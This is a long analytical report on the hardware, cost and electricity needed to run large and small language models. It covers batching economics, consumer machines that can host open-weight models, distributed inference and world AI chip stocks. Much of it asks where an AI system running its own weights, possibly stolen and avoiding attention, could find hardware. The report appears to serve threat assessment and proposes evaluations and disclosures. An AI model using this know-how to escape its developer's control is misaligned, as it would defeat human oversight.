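The simple formula is therefore most useful for slow machines. On the machine with 0.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, reading takes 32 milliseconds per token, so delays of a few dozen microseconds each hardly matter. For a fast server, the formula gives a speed several times too high.

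### Why one agent pays so much per token

Companies that sell access to a model use each reading of its weights for many conversations at once, a practice called batching. With a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a batch of 100 conversations needs the same reading as one, so each token needs a hundredth as much reading. Larger batches stop saving time per token once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Erdil's formula gives a limit of about 300 conversations with the H100's specifications.

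Mixture-of-experts models benefit more slowly from batching, since different conversations need different experts. For each token, Mistral Large 4 uses four experts selected from 128, plus one that every token uses. If tokens choose experts evenly and independently, as Erdil assumes, each token has a 31 in 32 chance of skipping a particular selectable expert, so a batch of *b* tokens uses a share of 1 − (31/32)^*b* of them. The published sizes imply that about 1,030 billion parameters are in the selectable experts and about 20 billion are in parts that every token uses. At 4 bits per parameter, the amounts of data read are as follows.

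| Conversations in the batch | Weights read per pass | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 GB | 26 GB |
| 8 | 125 GB | 16 GB |
| 32 | 339 GB | 11 GB |
| 256 | 525 GB | 2 GB |
| 1,024 | 525 GB | 0.5 GB |

An agent that runs eight tasks at once reduces the amount of weight data read from memory per token by less than half, while a company with a thousand simultaneous users reduces it by 98%. Each token uses only a twentieth of this model's weights, so arithmetic would not limit speed on H100s until a batch contained about 6,000 conversations.

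Erdil's results for DeepSeek-V3 show that tokens are much cheaper when the hardware serves many users at once. At $2 per hour for each H100, the efficient arrangement used 54 chips for 247 simultaneous conversations, gave each user 116 tokens per second and cost $1.10 per million tokens. The fastest arrangement for a single user, with 14 chips, would cost $28 and produce 774,000 tokens per hour, or about $36 per million. A lone user could save money by using fewer chips, but it takes nine H100s to hold the 8-bit weights. Even if nine chips could reach the same speed, the cost would be $23 per million tokens, about 20 times that of the 54-chip arrangement.

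The gap is even larger on newer hardware. Nvidia reported that a server with eight B200s produced 58,582 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3. That is about 170 times the 340 tokens per second that SemiAnalysis measured for one user of GLM-5 on the same kind of server. At the July 2026 rental price of $7.80 per chip-hour in Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200 Infographic 2* (2026), a million tokens would cost about $51 for the single user and about $0.30 on the full server. The comparison is rough because the models, number formats and tests differ, but these differences probably explain only a small part of the gap.

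Hosts also have to choose between serving each user faster and processing more text per chip. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* cites results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on B300 chips. In the agent test, each chip processed 4,051 tokens per second when every user got 100 tokens per second, but 2,027 when every user got 200. The per-chip figures may include input as well as output.

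Long tasks reduce the large host's advantage because every conversation has its own cache, which the chips have to read separately. Erdil calculated that Mistral Large 2 needs 36 gigabytes of cache reads for each token of output when working with texts of 100,000 tokens. The model's weights take up 244 gigabytes, so once a batch has more than seven conversations, the chips spend more time reading caches than weights. The cache reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens, however many customers the host has. More efficient caches greatly reduce this cost, but long tasks still run more slowly. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, a B300 server could give each user of DeepSeek V4 Pro 200 tokens per second on short texts, but none of the systems with results reached that speed in the agent test.

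Batching also means that the smallest machine an AI system could use to run its own weights has more capacity than one agent needs. The B300 server in SemiAnalysis' cache measurements was running 384 agent sessions at once. A system would need a comparable server to run even one copy of the model. If it had enough work or customers, it could then run hundreds of sessions in parallel for roughly the same hourly cost as one.

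### Electricity and purchase price

Quilici and colleagues ran the AgentX benchmark on more than 1,000 chips with about 2 megawatts, or nearly 2 kilowatts per chip, which supports the estimate of about 16 kilowatts for eight accelerators and their overheads. Older chips need less. VRLA Tech, which sells servers, says in *Mistral Medium 3.5 Released* that a machine with four H100s or H200s draws at least 2.5 kilowatts under sustained load, so eight would need at least 5 kilowatts before cooling.

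An office or small workshop with a suitable electrical connection could supply 16 kilowatts, but its cooling system would have to remove that much heat around the clock. Over a year, the server would use about 140,000 kilowatt-hours. Batching also reduces the energy used per token. At 16 kilowatts, the server would use about 0.3 joules per token when generating 58,582 tokens per second, compared with up to 47 joules per token for a single user at 340 tokens per second.

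Sellers usually quote prices for these servers individually, so rental rates are the easiest way to estimate what one costs. Eight B200s rented continuously at $7.80 per chip-hour bring in about $547,000 a year. The owner has to cover electricity, space and idle hours, and recover the purchase price within the few years before the chips lose most of their value. This suggests a price in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, though the estimate would be too high if a shortage had pushed rents well above what the hardware cost.

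### Models whose size is secret

Estimating the hardware a model needs requires knowing its parameter count, which the leading closed developers do not publish. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a stand-in for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5. They wrote that it is in the same range as those models but gave no evidence, so the comparison is best treated as an informed guess.

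If the guess is right, a stolen or leaked copy of such a model would need noticeably more hardware than Mistral Large 4. Kimi K3, compressed as much as the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4, would take up about 1,630 gigabytes. That is too large for one server with eight B200s, but it would fit on one with eight B300s, which holds 2,160 gigabytes. Wijk's hypothetical model of 10 trillion parameters needed 20 servers with eight H100s each at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it could fit on three servers with eight B300s each.

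The memory a model needs grows in proportion to its number of parameters, so if the true size is three times the estimate, the system needs three times as many chips. It could then require a small cluster instead of a single server, and a cluster is harder to buy, power and conceal. It would not require a whole data centre, since even a model of 10 trillion parameters would need a few dozen of the newest chips. The estimate could also be too high. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters, about 30% fewer than Mistral Large 4, and scored within a point of it on Terminal-Bench, so ability is a poor guide to size.

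A closed model's price and speed are mostly evidence of its active parameters. They are weak evidence of its total parameters, because a developer can add experts without slowing the model much for a single user. Speed also depends on how many customers share a chip and whether the developer uses a small model to draft tokens. Erdil had to use an unofficial account of GPT-4's design to include GPT-4 in the calculations.

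A developer could establish how much hardware its own model needs by disclosing the model's total parameters, active parameters, bits per parameter and cache size per token. If it did not want competitors to see these figures, it could give them to an outside evaluator in confidence. An even simpler disclosure would be the smallest set of chips on which its engineers have run the model at full quality, and the speed they got for one user.

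For open-weight models, the main gap in the evidence is how well compressed versions perform on long tasks. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains that every result comes with a public recipe and log, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat it. However, AgentX replays sessions with synthetic text, so it measures speed but not how well the model did the work. Researchers could run Mistral Large 4 at 8, 4 and 2 bits on real agent tasks of more than 64,000 tokens and count how many it finishes at each level. That would show whether a capable agent needs eight data-centre chips, four, or only a well-equipped desktop computer.

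## Which models run on computers anyone can buy

Mistral Large 4 has about 40 times as many parameters as the models that run on a gaming computer. But anyone can buy a gaming computer, so it would be an obvious place for an AI system to run if it were trying to avoid attention. Whether that would work depends on how capable a model of 15 or 20 gigabytes can be.

### The lag on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. To estimate how large a model each card could hold, it allowed about 0.54 bytes per parameter for weights stored at 4 bits, about 7 gigabytes of KV cache for a text of 8,000 tokens, and 2 gigabytes for the software. By this estimate, Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters, and the newer RTX 5090, which has 32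 gigabytes, can hold one with about 40 billion.

Epoch AI then collected scores on four measures. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of subjects. LM Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines many tests into one number. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best small models and another to the best models overall, then calculated the average time between the lines.

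| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

Epoch AI summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months for models running on a card that cost less than $2,500. The three shortest lags are closer to one finding than to three, because the Intelligence Index includes both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The lag was longest on LM Arena, but small models were catching up there too, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

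Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that any ability of the best models would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If that includes the ability to survive without a developer, gaming computers could host such a system within a year of its first appearance in a data centre. It also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. None of the four measures tests long tasks specifically.

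### Newer readings

The list of Epoch AI's work in its *Open-weight models* includes no repeat of the comparison as of November 2026. Other results from 2026 suggest the lag is still about 6 to 12 months.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored as high on its index as OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort, and that Google's Gemma 4 31B matched GPT-5 at low effort. GPT-5 was eight months old at the time. The small models probably lagged the best models by somewhat more than eight months, because they were not matched against GPT-5 at its highest effort.

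The Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale using many benchmarks, gives a longer lag. Epoch AI scored a hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model small enough to run on an RTX 5090, at 144.9 in February 2026. The best model overall had reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, about 11 months earlier, according to Epoch AI's series of top scores. The small model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141 to 151, and the lag anywhere from six months to more than fourteen.

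In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, which Willison runs on a laptop. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) called it "truly astonishing". Its score was within a point of that of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.3, released three days earlier than Qwen3.8-27B, scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

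Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, and its page *Qwen3.8 27B* now lists the same model at 20, down from 52. The model's weights have not changed, so the drop comes from the revision. A lag calculated with one version of the index may not hold under the next, particularly if the new tests are of a kind that small models do poorly on.

Small models are improving quickly compared with other small models. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* uses another combined measure, on which K2 Horizon 7B scores 263. Gemma 4 31B, one of the two best models of its size in April, scores 254. At 4 bits each, K2 Horizon's 7 billion weights would take up less than 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

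### Open models of any size

Models that run on a gaming card lag behind the best models partly because the card has little memory and partly because the best models are closed. Epoch AI measured the lag from closed models in May 2026. For each day from January to May, it compared the best open-weight model available that day with earlier models, and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate.

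The test for "significantly better" is lenient toward open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the simulated re-runs of the scoring. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also noted that companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a simpler comparison and found a lag of 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

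Together with the figures for small models, this suggests that fitting a model onto a gaming card adds roughly two to seven months to the lag. These lags apply only to published models. A stolen copy of the newest closed model would have no lag, but it would probably be far too large for a gaming card.

### Whether the lag is longer for agents

An agent that must support itself has to finish long tasks without help, and scores on science questions are weak evidence that a model can do that. Qwen published results comparing Qwen3.8-27B with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out six months earlier. The small model scored 73% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a command line, and Opus 4.6 scored 78%. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, the small model led 84% to 73%. On NL2Repo-Bench, which asks for a whole code repository, it trailed 42% to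 48%.

If these figures are right, the lag for agent work is also around six months. But they come from the model's developer, and two of the tests on which it beat Opus 4.6 are Qwen's own. It also beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, but that comparison is unfair because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model and used the score Anthropic had reported for Opus. On a harder set of tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Qwen3.8-27B passed only 20% on the first attempt.

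Independent results from April also show small models doing well at agent tasks. Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5 27B a score of 55 on its agent tests and GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort 46. The small models did much worse on factual knowledge. On a test that measures both knowledge and how well a model avoids making things up, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42, Gemma 4 31B −45, and GPT-5 −10. More reasoning effort did not close this gap, because knowledge depends heavily on the number of parameters. An agent with an internet connection can look facts up, but only if it notices that it doesn't know them. In tasks that last for days, a confident mistake early on can spoil the work that follows.

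Public benchmarks may also understate how far open models trail closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared the two on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot easily train on. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten on the private ones. The analysis suggests that the gap in real work is probably larger still, though it calls this speculation. Faulty hosting by the companies that ran the open models for testing may explain some of the gap on the private benchmarks.

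In November 2025, METR tested Kimi K2, a large Chinese open-weight model, and estimated that it could finish tasks that take a skilled person 58 minutes about half the time. That was about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older. For an 80% success rate, the task length fell to 15 minutes. The failure rate matters for an agent running on its own, since nobody would be there to catch its mistakes.

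Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested computer-security skills and found that the best open model of June 2026 trailed closed models by about four months on narrow tasks and seven months on longer ones. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also placed that model well below the strongest closed ones.

According to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, many of these comparisons use too simple a set-up. They give the model a command line and a fixed limit on tokens, while developers train their models to work inside fuller scaffolding such as Claude Code. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow, but neither model fits on a gaming card. For agents on gaming cards, a lag of about a year seems a safer assumption than six months, and the evidence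 does not rule out a longer one.

### Long tasks on a small card

Epoch AI's size limits assumed a text of 8,000 tokens, but the median request in the AgentX coding sessions contained 88,000. Epoch AI calculated that, under its assumptions, 20,000 tokens would need about 16 gigabytes of cache. An RTX 5090 would then have room for only 25 billion parameters, and no gaming card could hold the cache for the median AgentX request.

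Newer designs have largely removed this obstacle. According to Qwen, only 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use ordinary attention, which needs a cache that grows with the text. The others keep a record of fixed size. Each of the 16 layers stores four keys and four values per token, each made up of 256 numbers. At one byte per number, the 16 layers together need about 33 kilobytes per token, compared with about 870 kilobytes under Epoch AI's assumption. The cache would take up 2.9 gigabytes for the median AgentX request and 8.6 gigabytes for the longest text the model supports without adjustment, 262,144 tokens. With 14.6 gigabytes of weights and 2 gigabytes of software, the longest text would bring the total to 25.2 gigabytes, which fits on an RTX 5090.

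Speed is adequate too. Intelligibberish's *Open Weight LLM Showdown Week 11* (2026), an anonymous blog post and so a weak source, reports about 35 tokens per second for Qwen3.5 27B on an RTX 4090 at 4 bits. Running all day, that card would produce about 3 million tokens, or 60% of the daily output of Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent. Quality remains in doubt because Qwen did not publish scores for a 4-bit version, and Mistral AI's warning about long texts at 4 bits may apply to other models.

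### Desktops with more memory

Gaming cards have fast memory but little of it. Some desktop computers instead have a large pool of slower memory that the processor and graphics chip share. Apple's Mac Studio came with up to 512 gigabytes in 2025, and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small workstation for AI developers, has 128.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Launch price | Speed limit, Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits |
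|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (card only) | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 | 69 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 (card only) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 | 123 tokens/s |
| DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $3,999 | 19 tokens/s |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | about $9,500 | 56 tokens/s |

The last column is the calculated speed limit for short texts. The 35 tokens per second on the RTX 4090, for a model of the same size, is about half that card's limit. The DGX Spark is a poor choice for a dense model such as Qwen3.8-27B, but it suits mixture-of-experts models. It can hold Mistral Small 4 and would read only about 3 gigabytes per token, so its limit would be over 80 tokens per second.

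The Mac Studio matters more for independence because it could host GLM-5.3, one of the best open-weight models. The model's 4-bit weights would take up about 400 gigabytes and fit in the memory of the largest configuration, which cost less than $10,000. If GLM-5.3 reads as much data per token as GLM-5, which is the same size, its maximum speed would be about 36 tokens per second, and half of that would still be usable. For someone who can afford that computer, the lag would be closer to the lag for open models of any size.

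These machines are slow to process long inputs, which the table does not show. This matters for agents because they read far more text than they write. When Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8-27B, the model took in 77 tokens for every token it produced. Reading speed depends on arithmetic speed, and desktops are far slower at arithmetic than data-centre chips. Qwen3.8-27B needs about 4.8 quadrillion operations to read 88,000 tokens, so a computer that sustains 50 trillion per second would take at least 95 seconds to start answering. The cache lets the agent skip most of this work at later steps, but only as long as the earlier text stays the same.

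Linking several desktops provides enough memory for larger models. Two of the 512-gigabyte Macs, which cost about $19,000 together at launch, could hold the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4. For a single user, three could hold the 4-bit weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which would take up about 1,300 gigabytes. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* predicts that few teams can serve the model's 2.4 trillion parameters themselves, which is true of a service with many customers. If each machine runs its own share of the layers in turn, the extra machines add memory but do not generate one user's text faster.

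### Robots, vehicles and single-model chips

Robots and cars also carry computers that can run language models. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, has the same memory and bandwidth as the DGX Spark, so it could hold Mistral Small 4 or run Qwen3.8-27B at up to 19 tokens per second. Many smaller robots use modules with 8 gigabytes, which have room for a 7-billion-parameter model. On either computer, the language model would have to share the memory with the software that controls the robot's vision and movement.

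The Thor draws up to 130 watts, or about a kilowatt-hour every eight hours, which is a heavy load for a walking robot's battery. Nvidia also sells a version of the chip for vehicles, and a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery could power a 130-watt computer for about 19 days. But car manufacturers usually control which software the onboard computer accepts and can update it remotely, so an AI system running there would be under the manufacturer's control instead of its developer's.

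A few chips are built for a single model. In February 2026, the start-up Taalas announced a chip with Llama 3.1 8B wired into its circuits and reported speeds of about 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model from 2024. It scored 26% on GPQA Diamond in data collected by Epoch AI, compared with 25% for guessing. A system with different weights could not run on such a chip, so these chips would help AI systems run independently only if the makers had already built a sufficiently capable model into them.

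### One model spread over the internet

In principle, many small computers in different homes could also run a large model together, with the layers divided among them as in Wijk's example of 20 servers, but sending data between homes would make the model slow. If a message takes 50 milliseconds to reach the next machine, a token needs half a second to pass through ten machines, and the next token cannot start until that one has finished. One user gets at most two tokens per second, even if the machines do their calculations instantly.

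At that speed, the system would produce about 170,000 tokens a day, or 3% of what Bollinger and colleagues' active agent produces. Faster chips would not raise this speed. Using a small model to draft tokens could raise it to eight tokens per second if each pass through the machines produced four tokens.

Petals, a research system that lets volunteers share their graphics cards, shows that the method works. Its developers reported in 2023 that it ran the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 at up to six tokens per second. That is about 170 milliseconds per token, roughly enough for three 50-millisecond steps. A model many times larger would need more machines or better-equipped ones.

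Long texts are also slow to send between machines. Wijk's hypothetical model passes on about 32 kilobytes per token, so 88,000 tokens of input come to 2.9 gigabytes at every step. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need 19 minutes to send that. If one volunteer switched off their computer, its part of the cache would be lost and another machine would have to rebuild it. This way of running a model might suit work that can wait, such as sorting a large collection of documents, but it does not suit an agent that has to respond to people or to changing websites. A few well-equipped desktops in one room would do the same job much better.

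### Scarce memory and longer tasks

Small models keep improving, but memory has become harder to buy. The companies that make memory for consumer computers also supply data centres, which pay more. Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling to consumers under its Crucial brand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so data centres' demand for memory may stay high for some time.

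The launch prices in the table are therefore probably too low for anyone buying in late 2026. The shortage matters most for desktops with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, since memory makes up so much of their cost. It matters less for running a 27-billion-parameter model, which needs about 15 gigabytes for its weights, and it doesn't affect the gaming computers people already own. As developers make small models more capable, those computers can run better models without new memory.

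The growing amount of text that models produce per task has the opposite effect. According to Epoch AI, average answer length was growing 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8-27B took 28.8 minutes per task on a host that produced 64 tokens per second. If it spent all that time writing, it produced about 110,000 tokens per task. For the same output, an RTX 4090 at 35 tokens per second would need 53 minutes, and the ten computers on the internet would need more than 15 hours.

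A data centre can handle longer answers by adding chips and running tasks in parallel, but someone with one gaming card has to wait. If the small models of 2027 match today's best ones but write five times as much per task, a task that now takes an hour on that card would take five hours. That would be acceptable for work without a deadline, but the agent would complete fewer than five tasks a day. Growth in compute per task can therefore cancel much of the gain from better small models, even if the lag measured by benchmark scores stays the same, because benchmarks seldom count time. Some models avoid this by writing less. In Artificial Analysis' April tests, Gemma 4 31B used 39 million tokens to finish the index and Qwen3.5 27B used 98 million, though their scores were only three points apart.

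### The missing measurement

None of these results shows whether an agent on a consumer machine could keep itself running. A direct test would run a current model such as Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits on one RTX 5090, and GLM-5.3 on a 512-gigabyte desktop, for several weeks in a controlled setting. The testers would give each agent a fixed starting budget and a supply of unpublished tasks with realistic prices, and would not help when it got stuck. Running the best closed models from six, twelve and eighteen months earlier on the same tasks with the same scaffolding would directly measure how many months the agents on consumer machines lag behind.

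The most informative result would be the value of the work each machine completed correctly per day, minus electricity, a share of the purchase price and the cost of mistakes. The testers should also record how this changed over the weeks, because an agent that earns money for three days and then repeats the same error for a month is not sustaining itself. If the gaming card's work was worth more than its costs throughout, any capable gaming computer would count as a possible host. If this was true only of the larger desktop, there would be far fewer possible hosts, and the price of memory would matter much more.

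## How many AI chips are made and who holds them

No chip company publishes a full count of the AI chips it has sold. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, which infers them from company accounts and reports them in H100-equivalents (H100e). The estimates cover only data-centre chips, so they are useful for models the size of Mistral Large 4 but much less useful for models that fit on a gaming computer.

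### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains how Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from that revenue. It first splits the revenue between chip models, relying mostly on what Nvidia tells investors. It then divides the revenue for each model by an average price estimated from press reports and analysts. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI divided an estimated $23.3 billion in B300 revenue by $43,000 per chip to get about 541,000 chips.

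Prices are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 or H200 sold in 2025 at $22,000 to $30,000. The range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and the revenue from those sales includes the rest of the server. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimated number of chips is about 9% too low.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips (the generation of the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancel, leaving the model's total too low by about 0.9 million H100 equivalents, or roughly 5% of everything sold by then, which is a good result for a count based on revenue.

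Chip numbers for the other makers are harder to estimate. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that handles their physical design and production, so Epoch AI estimates Google's purchases from Broadcom's revenue and a model of what each chip costs to make. It relies on one disclosure and the size of known data centres for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei. Its 90% intervals mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, and it is least confident about Amazon.

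Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming cards and chips for cars. It also treats sales of the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip from Nvidia, as zero, although one analyst forecast $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales in 2023. These omissions hardly affect estimates of large companies' computing power, but a small operator might well own this kind of hardware.

### The world stock

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Not all of these chips were running, because installation takes time. About 16 million H100e were in operation if chips go into service one quarter after delivery, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

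The world total has probably doubled since the end of 2025, from about 20 million H100e to around 40 million in autumn 2026. This estimate rests on two rough calculations. Companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI reported in October 2026, they sold another 19 million by the end of September, for a total of 39 million. The second calculation starts from the stock of about 16 million in September 2025, which would reach 42 million at the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

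The number of chips grows more slowly than their total computing power because newer chips are more powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100e. In its January data, the figure for the same quarter of 2025 was about 780,000 TPUs, equal to 0.8 million H100e. Unless Epoch AI has since revised the older figure, the computing power of Google's quarterly TPU shipments grew 2.5-fold in a year while the number of chips barely changed.

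Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. This makes little difference, since all chips sold in 2022 and 2023 add up to only 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the stock at the end of 2025.

### Why the growth estimate fell

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October 2026, it estimated that new capacity had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

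Most of the difference between the January and October estimates comes from the years they cover. The January estimate is based on one line fitted to sales from 2022 to 2025, including the rush for H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which made the line steeper. The October estimate uses only sales after that surge.

The slowdown was already visible in the January data. Sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose nearly sixfold, from about 117,000 H100e in the first quarter of 2023 to 693,000 a year later. Sales by all the makers in the data rose 2.9-fold between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, from 1.4 million H100e to 3.9 million.

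Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Nvidia was also between two generations of chips. It had started to ship the new one, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July. Sales in late 2026 and early 2027 should show whether any slowdown was temporary.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

The H100e measures arithmetic speed, not memory, so it can be badly misleading about which chips could host a model. Epoch AI counts both a B200 and a B300 as 2.5 H100e, although the B300 has about 50% more memory. Kimi K3 at 4 bits would fit on eight B300s but not on eight B200s.

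The H20 is a more extreme case. Nvidia designed it for China by cutting the H100's arithmetic speed to meet American export rules, so it counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. Epoch AI's January data include about 1.5 million H20s, equal to 224,000 H100e, or around 1% of the world stock. In groups of eight, they would make 187,000 servers, each with enough memory for the 4-bit file of Mistral Large 4, while 224,000 H100s would make 28,000 servers of eight.

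The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026, partly solves this problem. Agent capacity, as measured by the index, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so an average H100e could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Chips with similar arithmetic speed can produce text at very different rates. In SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, each chip in a GB300 rack, which joins 72 chips with very fast connections, produced 5,601 tokens per second when each user received 50 tokens per second. A B300 chip outside such a rack produced 3,504. The GB300 chip produced 60% more text with only about 10% more arithmetic speed. The faster connections probably explain most of the remaining difference, though the software also differed.

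Identical chips can do different amounts of work depending on how they are set up. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a set-up in which one group of chips processes the input and another generates the output. Each group can then specialise, so the owner gets more work from the chips even though their official specifications have not changed.

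The new index is a better guide than H100e to how much work data centres can do, but an AI system that needs somewhere to run may not be able to use much of the 4.6-fold growth. Epoch AI believes that Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each GB300 rack, and the chips in each rack draw about 100 kilowatts before cooling and other overheads. A server with eight older chips fits into far more buildings. The most important number for hosting is how many separate groups of connected chips have enough memory for a particular model, which neither the index nor H100e counts.

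### Kimi K2.6 on 3.4 million chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the newest chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. In May 2026, it was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index, about level with GPT-5 from the previous August. The estimate covers every GB200 and GB300 that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 1.9 million and 1.5 million chips respectively, in 48,000 racks. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

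The estimate compares the time a rack needs for arithmetic with the time it needs to move data, and assumes the rack can do both at once. Suppose a GB200 rack serves users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. The arithmetic takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user. Reading the weights 1,000 times takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are, and reading the caches adds half a millisecond per user. The two times are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that, a larger batch does not increase the rack's output.

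With 25,000 tokens of input, that point comes at only 130 users, because the work of relating each token to all earlier ones grows quickly as the text gets longer.

Real systems fall short of these ideal figures. Epoch AI adjusted its calculation to fit 111 test runs that SemiAnalysis did on an AI model with the same design, and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. It also added a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections reduced the estimated output of a GB200 rack on the shortest requests from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The results for all the racks together were as follows.

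| Input per request | Output of all racks | Equivalent number of highly active agents |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens/s | 346 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens/s | 104 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens/s | 8.6 million |

The last column divides the output by 58 tokens per second, the rate for Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent. The chips and their H100e are the same in every row, but the output varies 40-fold.

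The bottom row is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI assumed that the rack processes all 128,000 tokens of each request from scratch. SemiAnalysis found that in real coding sessions, a host can reuse its cache for most of the input. However, Kimi K2.6 is not the best model, and a larger one would produce fewer tokens on the same chips.

Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was 200 million to 4 billion per second and growing about tenfold a year, three times as fast as supply. Both numbers are uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind today's traffic are. If the estimate is roughly right, owners will have few idle chips, and an unapproved system would usually have to displace paying work.

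### Owners, users and locations

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The companies that develop the leading models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, while Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories and other work, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing hardware each laboratory used for research, training and inference in December 2025.

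| Laboratory | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

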